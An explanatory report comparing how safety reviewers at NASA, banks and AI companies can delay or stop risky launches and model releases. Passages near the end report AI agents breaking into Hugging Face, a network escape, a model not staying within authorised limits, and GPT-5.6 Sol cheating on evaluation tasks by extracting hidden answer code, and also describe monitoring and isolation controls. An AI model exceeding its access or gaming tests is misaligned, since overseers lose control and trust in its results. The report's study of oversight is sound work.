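The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money and could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. They attended the meetings about the foam strike but contributed little. The board also found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was in danger, when managers should have been asking for proof that it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had described the same reversal in 1986, after the Challenger accident.

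The board recommended a technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority could waive technical requirements. NASA adopted most of the recommendation. Programme managers still run each project, but technical authorities for engineering, safety and health now report through a separate chain, and managers need their agreement before accepting a risk to people's safety. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can file a formal dissent. Both sides then write down the facts and their positions and take them to the next level of management, if necessary as far as NASA's administrator, who makes the final decision.

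In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for the next shuttle flight because they wanted to redesign part of the fuel tank's foam first. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely. This doesn't show that Griffin was right, since even risky launches usually succeed, but he knew about the objections and took responsibility for the decision. The officials in his position before the 1986 Challenger launch couldn't take responsibility for overruling the engineers' objections because they didn't know about them.

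### Starliner

Starliner is a capsule that Boeing built to carry astronauts to the space station. On its first flight with a crew, in June 2024, five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and it temporarily lost full control of its movement. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the two astronauts docked safely. NASA then had to decide whether to bring them home in the same capsule.

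NASA encouraged open debate this time, with Challenger and Columbia in mind, according to PBS's *NASA decides 2 astronauts will stay in space until 2025*. Its safety chief, Russ DeLoach, recalled in The Space Review that at one stage most people wanted more data. On 24 August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty. The choice was close, but SpaceNews reported that NASA's representatives were unanimous, even though Boeing was willing to carry the crew. The astronauts could also stay on the station and return in a SpaceX capsule, so the cautious choice had fewer drawbacks than it often does.

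Starliner landed safely, so a crew would probably have survived. But another thruster failed on the way down, and if one more had failed, anyone on board would have died.

This looked like a success for the reforms, and in early 2025 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, praised NASA's handling of the mission (Tribou, 2025, *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*). An inquiry that NASA set up that February was much more critical. Its investigators interviewed 66 people about how the organisation had worked, according to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). Some recalled yelling in meetings. Others felt that managers at NASA and Boeing were lobbying for the capsule, which discouraged dissent, and that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe rather than Boeing having to show it was safe.

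The worst failures came before Starliner's crewed launch. Thrusters had failed on both earlier test flights, and NASA accepted the risk of more failures without resolving the overheating problem behind them. For 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight, the official launch date was less than six months away, which left little time for long investigations. In *Message from Jared Isaacman*, a letter to staff, NASA's new administrator adds that witnesses routinely thought the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched (Isaacman, 2026).

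A technical authority also needs information, because it can't object to a defect it doesn't know about. NASA had chosen a hands-off contract, and Isaacman concluded that this left the agency without the knowledge to certify the capsule confidently.

After the flight, NASA did not declare a mishap, partly out of concern for the programme's reputation, and the programme at first investigated itself. The damage cost more than 100 times the $2 million threshold for NASA's most serious category of mishap. The safety panel now thinks the failure to declare a mishap caused confusion during the mission about who had the authority to decide. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports the panel's recommendation that NASA make timely declarations mandatory.

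Isaacman has twice flown with Boeing's rival SpaceX and was criticising his predecessors, so he is not a neutral witness. But the investigators finished their report in November 2025, before he took office, and NASA accepted it as final. The inquiry has also affected the next decision. NASA has promised not to put another crew on Starliner until it understands and corrects the faults. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (June 2026) reported that even the next uncrewed flight could be a year away.

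### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use statistical models to estimate things such as how many borrowers will fail to repay. An error in a model can cost a bank a lot of money, but the people who build or use the model may have little reason to look for errors. In 2011 American bank supervisors therefore issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should check their models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank supervisor, adopted it with minor changes in 2017. The details here come from the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024).

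Its main principle is effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the competence, incentives and influence to bring about changes. Competence includes knowing the business as well as the mathematics. Reviewers have better incentives when they did not build the model, have no stake in its approval, and are paid for the quality of their criticism. Influence comes from formal authority, standing in the bank and the support of senior managers.

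A reviewer needs expertise, influence and no incentive to hide problems, and one who lacks any of these fails in a predictable way. An influential expert has a reason to keep quiet if their bonus depends on the product. An honest and influential reviewer who doesn't understand the model will miss its flaws. Thiokol's engineers understood the seals and wanted to stop the Challenger launch, but they had no influence once their managers had left the call.

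The supervisors also said that a bank could show its reviewers had influence by pointing to models it had changed because of their work. This is better evidence than an organisation chart, though it has the same weakness as any count of objections. The supervisors said that reviewers should have explicit authority to challenge developers and to raise their findings with more senior people. If reviewers found serious deficiencies, the bank was not to use the model, or was to use it only under very tight limits, until it had fixed them. If it could not fix them, it was to reject the model.

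The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, now in terms of expertise, independence, and the standing to bring about change, but it is looser in several ways:

- Review generally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may start using it earlier, with suitable controls.
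- For a model that performs badly, the new text suggests adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment, where the old one also called for rejecting models that could not be repaired.
- Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law.
- Generative AI, which produces text, images and the like, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, are outside its scope because they are new and changing rapidly.

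The agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks know well how to review a credit model, but until the agencies add guidance, they have nothing equivalent from them for a system like ChatGPT. The exception for urgent business needs may also matter, because an AI company racing a competitor could call almost any release urgent, much as the European Commission's departments did with their proposals in 2025.

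Both versions of the bank guidance draw on supervisors' and banks' experience, but neither compares losses at banks with strong and weak review. Effective challenge is therefore more useful as a list of what a reviewer needs than as proof that meeting those needs prevents disasters.

### Internal audit and its line to the board

A model reviewer examines the model, while an internal auditor examines whether the organisation reviewed it properly. Under the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, auditors generally check that the reviewers' work is rigorous and that the bank follows its own policies, rather than repeat the review.

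Internal auditors report directly to the board of directors, so the managers they criticise can't shelve their findings. In principle, they may see any internal information they need. They do nearly all of their work after a decision, so they are closer to the IMF's evaluation office than to a body that can block a decision before it is taken. An auditor could tell an AI company's board that executives had skipped a safety review before three of the last four releases, and the board could then make sure they did not skip the next review.

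Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, consider how this could work. They divide audits into three levels:

1. Model-level audits examine dangerous abilities and whether the model's safeguards block harmful outputs.
2. System-level audits examine security, monitoring and the response to incidents.
3. Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions, including release gates, the escalation of concerns and the controls on overrides.

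Audits of the model itself give the most direct evidence about it, but they go out of date fastest and disrupt releases the most. Governance audits are cheap and stay current longer, but can miss what happens in practice. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit bureau that had documented its risks and procedures but left known security flaws unrepaired. Attackers exploited those flaws in 2017.

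The paper also compares staffing an internal audit team with employees and hiring an outside firm. Employees know the company and can work inside its secure systems, but outsiders may doubt their independence, and some may have helped design the controls they audit. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the company, may also sell it consultancy, and needs access to sensitive data outside the company's own systems. The paper favours employing a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. A company can change the mix over time, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from a fully outsourced team to a mostly internal one between 2018 and 2024.

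Timing is the hardest problem. Most industries audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days. About three models would therefore be released between annual audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest rapid reviews of six to eight weeks for new risks, but even these could finish after a model like Claude Mythos Preview had reached outside partners. More frequent audits would also take safety staff away from other work and could cause "assurance fatigue".

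Gomez and colleagues acknowledge these costs and a shortage of people who understand both auditing and frontier models. They also cite earlier work on how hard it is to preserve independence in a fast-moving company led by its founders. A direct line to the board is less useful to an evaluator if the founder controls the board. The paper compares designs without testing any of them in a working company, so its ratings of cost and friction are informed judgements.

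### Which powers matter?

An internal evaluator needs early access first, because its other powers depend on knowing what is wrong. Starliner shows that an organisation can have technical authorities and a formal dissent process but lack the data to use them. An evaluator who joins when a product is nearly finished also faces managers who have already promised it to customers. The drawbacks of early access are mainly reduced secrecy and the time it takes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises.

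Access is of limited use if the company chooses which questions evaluators investigate. Columbia's engineers knew that foam had hit the wing but could not order the pictures that might have shown how badly it was damaged. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should set their own measures and criteria instead of checking the ones a company has picked. The Pentagon's test director has a similar power over test plans. Evaluators with this power also need a budget, since a right to run any test is of little use without computing power. They could waste that budget on unlikely dangers, so developers can reasonably comment on their plans, but not block them.

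In the Challenger case, direct access to the officials who made the final decision might have been enough. The NASA managers on the call with Thiokol's engineers had already argued against the engineers' advice not to launch. They told the director of their own centre about that advice, but nobody told the officials who made the final decision. An evaluator with access to the board must be able to report a finding in their own words, because a summary by the manager responsible can make a serious warning sound routine. Scheduled board meetings would be too slow for a case like Challenger, because boards meet only a few times a year and Thiokol's engineers had one night.

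A right to suspend deals with that problem. If a safety engineer at Thiokol or NASA had been able to hold the Challenger launch for 48 hours, senior officials would have had time to hear both sides, and the weather might have warmed up. Without such a right, time pressure favors those who want to go ahead. A suspension can be short, provided it lasts until someone more senior has read the evidence. The right would need limits, because an evaluator who renewed the suspension every two days would effectively have a veto.

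Requiring executives to write and sign any override takes almost no effort. A Thiokol manager signed the fax recommending launch, but it did not mention that the engineers still objected. If the form had required him to state the objection and explain why he rejected it, he would at least have had to tell NASA about it. Signatures also help later evaluators, such as the IMF's, who could not always tell who had made sensitive decisions during the euro crisis. A board could also count overrides, much as banks track how often staff set aside a model's output. Frequent overrides may mean the evaluators are too cautious if the decisions turn out well, but they point to a problem with the executives' judgment if the decisions turn out badly.

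Protected budget and tenure matter more for later cases than for the current one, because an evaluator without them can write one critical report but may not get to write another. Columbia's safety staff were funded by the programme they were meant to question. Thiokol demoted Allan McDonald, one of its engineers, after he told investigators about the call before Challenger's launch, and restored him only after members of Congress intervened. A fixed term and a budget that only the board can cut would make such retaliation harder. They could also protect an incompetent evaluator, so the board needs a way to dismiss one for stated reasons.

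McDonald's case also shows why a channel outside the firm can matter. If a board shares the executives' hopes for a product, an evaluator who reports only to that board has no one else to take concerns to. NASA's safety panel can take its concerns to Congress, but its early praise for the Starliner mission suggests that outsiders may know less than the insiders they would rely on to speak up. An outside channel also creates confidentiality problems, especially if a finding describes how to misuse a model, so a regulator with secure systems is a better recipient than a newspaper.

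These powers can partly replace one another. A company that lets its evaluators suspend a release for a long time has less need of an outside channel, while one with a weak board needs it more. If a company will grant only three powers, the best choice for a release that is still undecided seems to be early access, the right to suspend the release briefly, and an override that the board must sign. Together they ensure that someone finds the problem, that there is time to discuss it, and that a named person takes responsibility for the decision. Without protected tenure, however, evaluators may gradually stop using their access and their right to suspend.

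### What an override should cost

A simple model shows how a power short of a veto can change a decision. Suppose an evaluator has objected to a release. The executive in charge delays if

pL + S > D

where p is the chance of harm, L the loss the executive would bear, S the cost of overriding the evaluator, and D the cost of delay. S might include an awkward board meeting, damage to the executive's reputation or legal liability. The numbers below are invented, with L = 1,000 and D = 100 throughout.

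| Case | p | pL | Added cost of going ahead | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override costs nothing | 0.05 | 50 | 0 | 50 | Release |
| Override costs 60 | 0.05 | 50 | 60 | 110 | Delay |
| Possible later penalty of 80 | 0.05 | 50 | 20 | 70 | Release |
| Override costs 60, executive thinks harm unlikely | 0.001 | 1 | 60 | 61 | Release |
| Veto | 0.05 | 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | Delay |

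The later penalty of 80 is larger than the override cost of 60 but has much less effect. The executive has only a 50% chance of facing it and gives a future penalty half the weight of an immediate one, so it counts for only 80 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20 in the decision. The penalty itself would have to exceed 200 to change the decision. This is the difficulty with relying on retrospective evaluation alone, since a critical report in three years' time may be very damaging, but the executive may have left by then.

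A moderate override cost may not deter an executive who underestimates the danger. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. An executive who believed the managers' figure would regard nearly any delay as a waste, and an override cost of 60 in the model would not stop them. This is a reason for the evaluator, rather than the executive, to present the estimate of p to the board.

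Delay is not always right, however. In the table's first row, the executive expects to lose 50 by releasing and 100 by waiting. If L includes all the harm, the company should release, and an override cost of 60 wrongly makes it wait. The override cost improves the decision only if a release would also hurt people whose losses the executive ignores. If those losses add 2,000 to the harm, the full expected harm is 0.05 × 3,000 = 150, which exceeds 100, so the company should wait. Delay can also hurt outsiders, such as patients who need a new drug, and a fuller model would add that harm to D.

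Overriding an internal evaluator may become easier with repetition. The first override may embarrass an executive, but by the tenth it may be routine paperwork that an assistant completes. For overrides to stay difficult, somebody who can affect the executive's career has to read the executive's reasons for each one and sometimes reject them.

### Should the evaluator have a veto?

An internal evaluator with a veto could stop a release even if the executive is overconfident, bears little of the harm or has grown used to overriding objections. The company also could not override the veto to meet a deadline or sales target. When a mistake could kill many people outside the company, it is hard to defend letting the person who profits from a release make the final decision on whether it is safe.

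But a veto works well only if the evaluator has good judgement. In the example with 3,000 of total harm and a delay cost of 100, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above about 3.3%. An evaluator who expects blame for every accident, but none for a needless delay, might object at 1%. Each such veto would incur the delay cost of 100 to avoid an expected loss of 30. Nobody can overrule a veto, whereas a finite override cost lets an executive overrule a weak objection if the benefits are large enough.

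If an internal evaluator must approve releases, developers may look less hard for problems because they expect the evaluator to catch them, and executives can answer later criticism by pointing out that the evaluator approved the release. An evaluator who investigates a release they approved also faces a self-review threat, because they are judging their own decision. A separate team could investigate instead, but that would not restore the executives' sense that the decision was theirs.

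Even without a veto, each party can shift responsibility to the other. NASA's managers could cite Thiokol's signed recommendation to launch, while Thiokol's managers could point out that NASA made the decision. Making one person sign an override addresses this problem directly. A veto addresses it only if the evaluator's decision to allow a release is equally public and open to question.

Because executives can't overrule a veto, they also have a strong reason to influence the choice of the next evaluator or to press the current one for a softer finding, as Thiokol's managers did with their own engineers. An employee with a mortgage and shares in the company would struggle to resist that pressure for years. The power to suspend a release therefore seems better for an internal evaluator than a full veto. Only the board could lift the suspension, in writing and after hearing the evaluator.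 If some releases are dangerous enough to need a veto, someone outside the company should hold it.

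## Who can stop a release inside an AI company?

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, safety staff test a new model and advise on it, and senior people decide whether to release it. None of the three gives its internal evaluators a veto, though OpenAI does give one, at least on paper, to a committee of board members.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who advises** | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who test the model and assess its risks | Staff who write the safety case |
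| **Who decides** | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils of senior staff |
| **Who can reverse the decision** | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | The board of directors | Google's own leadership |
| **What the company publishes** | System cards | System cards and risk reports | Model cards and safety framework reports |

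These chains cover major releases. Less senior managers can decide earlier steps, as when Anthropic's research leadership opened Claude Mythos Preview to the staff.

### Three decision chains

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders from different departments, and management can reject its recommendations. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with "Critical" capability needs such safeguards even during development. The strength of the promise depends on what counts as "sufficiently", and management has the final say on that.

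Management can also change the requirements. The Decoder notes that OpenAI may adjust them if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A competitor's release could therefore make an evaluator's objection ineffective.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and decides with the chief executive whether a model's risks are acceptable. In 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He has the standing to stop a release, but as chief science officer he is near the top of the line of management that runs the activity, and the Evaluation Cooperation Group's standard puts evaluators outside that line.

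Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed the trust to choose a majority of the board, so the trustees could replace directors who ignored warnings. But they can't stop a release themselves, and a new director would probably arrive too late to affect the decision that caused the dispute.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now relies more on published risk reports and plans for future safety work. An evaluator who thought the safeguards inadequate could previously point to a written duty to stop, but may now have to persuade executives to stop while a competitor carries on.

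Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before general release of a model that has reached a critical level of capability. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. Internal councils judge whether it is adequate. Google has sometimes published its documentation late. It offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later, so outsiders could not use the card to question the release beforehand.

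Some of these promises have more legal force than others. California can penalise a developer that breaks the safety framework it publishes under the state's frontier AI law, SB 53. OpenAI wrote a separate document for this purpose in May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's corporate restructuring, calls it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. The coalition points out that the new document omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility to judge whether safeguards are sufficient, and that it mostly covers models deployed outside the company.

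When OpenAI (2026) announced the document, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. This is a reasonable explanation for having two documents, but it also means that the internal evaluators' role rests mainly on the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and keeps another "for real".

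### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had run the test without approval from the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. He said that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

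Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that some tests had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed those tests beforehand, though it approved them later. Both sides now agree that Microsoft skipped the review. Kokotajlo's claim that the board failed to act afterwards is less certain, because he was repeating what others had told him.

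OpenAI's directors did not know about it either, according to *The Optimist*, a 2025 book by the journalist Keach Hagey. She writes that an employee stopped one of the independent directors in a hallway after a long board meeting and asked about the missed approval. She also describes two other disputes about the same safety board:

- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the directors that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.
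- In 2023 Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the safety board's approval. When she checked with the company's top lawyer, he did not back this up.

Some of this evidence comes from people involved in firing Altman in November 2023, so it probably portrays him unfavorably. But even by Microsoft's account, a body with the power to approve deployments had no chance to use that power because nobody submitted the test to it in time.

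A small test is easy to leave out of a review process because the people running it may assume that a few users in one country do not amount to a deployment. If they are wrong, nobody finds out until later. Companies could reduce this risk by having someone other than the product team decide which tests need approval, and by blocking access to a model until the reviewers have finished. Anthropic blocked access during its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, so the rest of the staff could not start using the model early by mistake.

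OpenAI has since set up its own process for reviewing releases. It published the first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was at first a member, but he left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee reviews major releases, so the rules no longer leave the board out. People still dispute whether the committee is told everything it needs to know.

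### Does OpenAI's foundation use its powers?

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit foundation still appoints its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. One requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee became a committee of the foundation's board, with power to require safeguards or halt a release.

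The committee has used its authority at least twice. Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said there had been no pushback. On many other occasions, the committee delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review.

Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that a body above management has changed the timing of a release at an AI company. He was describing his own committee, but he was under oath. His account leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long, and what worried it. We also can't tell whether the executives accepted the delays because they had to or because they also wanted more time.

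The committee's members are directors rather than evaluators, and presumably relied on tests that OpenAI's staff had run. If so, those staff had a route to people who could overrule the managers, which Thiokol's engineers lacked before the Challenger launch. It would be useful to know whether the evaluators asked for the delays or the committee came up with them.

Not For Private Gain finds the testimony encouraging but doubts that the committee can do its job properly, for several reasons:

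- All its members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that the foundation has any staff to help them oversee the company. It has hired people for its grant-making and general operations.
- Everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter also sits on the company's board. OpenAI had promised a second foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring but had not named one after ten months.
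- The two newest directors run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.
- OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, although it had promised to review it at least once a year. It classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in hacking before the framework described what safeguards such a model needs.

The lack of staff seems the most serious of these problems. A part-time director can read a summary and ask good questions, but can't easily check whether it left something out. Before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test involved and advised that stopping it "was not required". It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about these warning signs.

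OpenAI has answered part of this criticism. It said the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and in August it also promised new safeguards and an updated framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it prepared these changes, but restarted it on 28 August. These steps address the complaint that the framework was out of date, but they do not give the committee more staff or separate the two boards.

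California's attorney general can press OpenAI harder than a campaign group can, and in November 2026 he sued the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and accused OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court, but he would have had less reason to sue if the foundation's oversight had worked as the attorneys general intended.

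### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

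Here internal testing almost certainly changed a deployment decision. The company planned a release, got a bad test result and then did not go ahead. It is much less clear that the researchers constrained management, because the reports do not show that management still wanted to release after seeing the results.

Management had good reasons of its own to wait. The company had just stopped training its most capable models because of the network escape of 20 September, and had spent the summer explaining the Hugging Face attack. In terms of the previous section's model, both the chance of harm and the executive's own loss if harm occurred must have looked larger than before. Delay could therefore have been the better choice even if overriding the researchers had carried no penalty.

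On the day of the Reuters report, OpenAI published a proposal for required safety documentation during training. In it, OpenAI called full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". By 18 November, when it described its reviews before each stage of a model's life, OpenAI was introducing a safety-case process to seek stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. ITHome reports that OpenAI expects its measures to slow releases.

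The November post also describes what OpenAI does at each stage:

1. During research, models train without access to the live internet, inside several layers of isolation. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.
2. During internal deployment, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring for leaks of data and attempts to get around restrictions.
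3. For external deployment, OpenAI adds protections against misuse by customers and against misaligned behaviour on a much larger scale.

OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order. The switch is part of the systems that run the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own. Without it, any right to suspend work would be less useful. But in June the people responding to the suspicious activity did not think they needed to stop the test, and a faster switch would not have changed their minds. The switch would help evaluators more if they could use it without permission from the team whose work they wanted to stop.

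### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about slowing AI development, which also described what his own company was doing. Many reports treated the company's measures as a single pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes a six-week delay in training under a headline about a release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, likewise opens by applying the six weeks to a model's release, but then quotes a passage in which Amodei describes the delays to release and internal use separately. There were four measures:

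| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Stage affected |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next-generation model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Training |
| General release of some new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Public release |
| Full staff use of one frontier model | While it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls | Internal deployment |
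| Use of each new frontier model for research on more capable ones | 14 days after training | Internal deployment |

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next AI model by six weeks to give itself time to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment. It said it might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of data, so delaying it does not hold back a model that already exists. Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. Smaller research projects continued, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

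Anthropic paused general releases after finding that its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. The limit on staff use also followed a safety assessment of some kind, since Anthropic kept testing while the limit was in place. In both cases, evidence about a particular risk seems to have changed a deployment decision, so they show the value of internal evaluation better than the six-week delay, which got most of the headlines.

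The 14-day rule exempts work on safety, security and alignment. Anthropic decides which projects qualify, and the same project can make a model both safer and more capable. A team that wanted to avoid the wait would have an incentive to describe its work as safety research.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, an opinion piece in the newsletter Tech Trenches, argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the training delay, because only the company knew the original date and will decide when it is ready. The piece also points out that Anthropic had already told investors about the delay on 26 October, in the documents for its stock market listing. The author accepts that the company probably did move something, since a false statement in those documents would carry legal risk.

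Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, according to Tech Trenches. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also mentions these updates. The release pause therefore can't have covered every new model throughout the autumn.

The cost of the delays is hard to estimate. Amodei called them costly, and holding back a finished model must lose some revenue. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the essay appeared, but this is weak evidence that investors were not very worried, because a major index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

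A company also risks less by delaying a release if a competitor waits too. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that their company had taken a similar step with its next flagship model (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). Anthropic and OpenAI then each had less reason to fear that the other would pull ahead. An internal evaluator at either company would have found it easier to argue for caution that week, even without any new powers.

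### Has an evaluator ever stopped a release?

Showing that an internal evaluator constrained a release requires evidence that the evaluator objected, that management wanted to go ahead anyway, and that the objection stopped the release. No public case clearly meets all three conditions.

OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns. This comes close to a case of someone stopping a release against management's wishes, but management may have agreed with the researchers as soon as it saw the results. Anthropic's chief executive announced and defended the company's November restrictions himself, and there is no sign that anyone forced them on him. The strongest candidates are the committee's two requests for delay at OpenAI, because management presumably had a release date in mind each time. Still, the committee was made up of directors, and its requests only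 postponed the models.

The absence of such a case does not prove that internal evaluators are powerless, because executives may fix or drop a model before anyone objects, and companies rarely publicize internal disagreements. Executives may also have overruled their evaluators more often than outsiders know, and the public record would look the same either way.

Executives and evaluators may also mostly agree, because many executives worry about the same dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out. An evaluator with good access and a direct line to the board could tell him, but he and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still decide whether to believe the evaluator. Amodei wants legally enforceable rules because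 he does not think voluntary commitments are enough.

Companies could clear up much of this uncertainty by publishing a short record of each major release, with the planned date, the evaluators' recommendation, management's decision and any later change by the board. Some details of dangerous capabilities would have to stay secret, but companies could still disclose that management had overruled a recommendation. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish part of this record in its first annual report on its mission, including when and how the Safety and Security Committee has delayed or halted a model. Outsiders could then at least tell how long the two delays that Kolter described lasted.

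## What can outside evaluators change before an AI model is released?

AI companies also invite outsiders to test their models. These evaluators' jobs do not depend on the chief executive's goodwill, but they need the company to give them access to the model, time to study it, and often permission to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says outside assessments confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence about them. On this account, outsiders help produce the evidence and the company decides what to do about it.

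### One assessment, from contract to publication

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies what AI models can do without human help. In June 2026 it published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. Reuters saw a contract between an AI company and an evaluator, and reports that such terms can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

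OpenAI gave METR access over the internet to the final version of the model and to a version METR calls "railfree". That presumably means OpenAI had removed the safeguards that make a model refuse requests. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. This helps an evaluator tell whether a model can't do a task or is refusing it.

OpenAI also supplied internal information:

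- a guide to setting up Codex, its coding software, for outside tests;
- answers to METR's questions about risk;
- scores from other tests;
- accounts of the model's misbehaviour inside the company.

The setup guide matters because a model can do much more with well-configured tools. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models as chatbots.

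METR then gave the model software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating:

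- about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, with a 95% range of 5 to 40 hours;
- 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

The top of the second range is more than five years of full-time work, so the measurement provides very little information. METR did not consider any of the figures robust, but it still concluded that the model had not reached the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This conclusion mattered most for release, and METR based it partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on test scores shared by OpenAI, the company under assessment.

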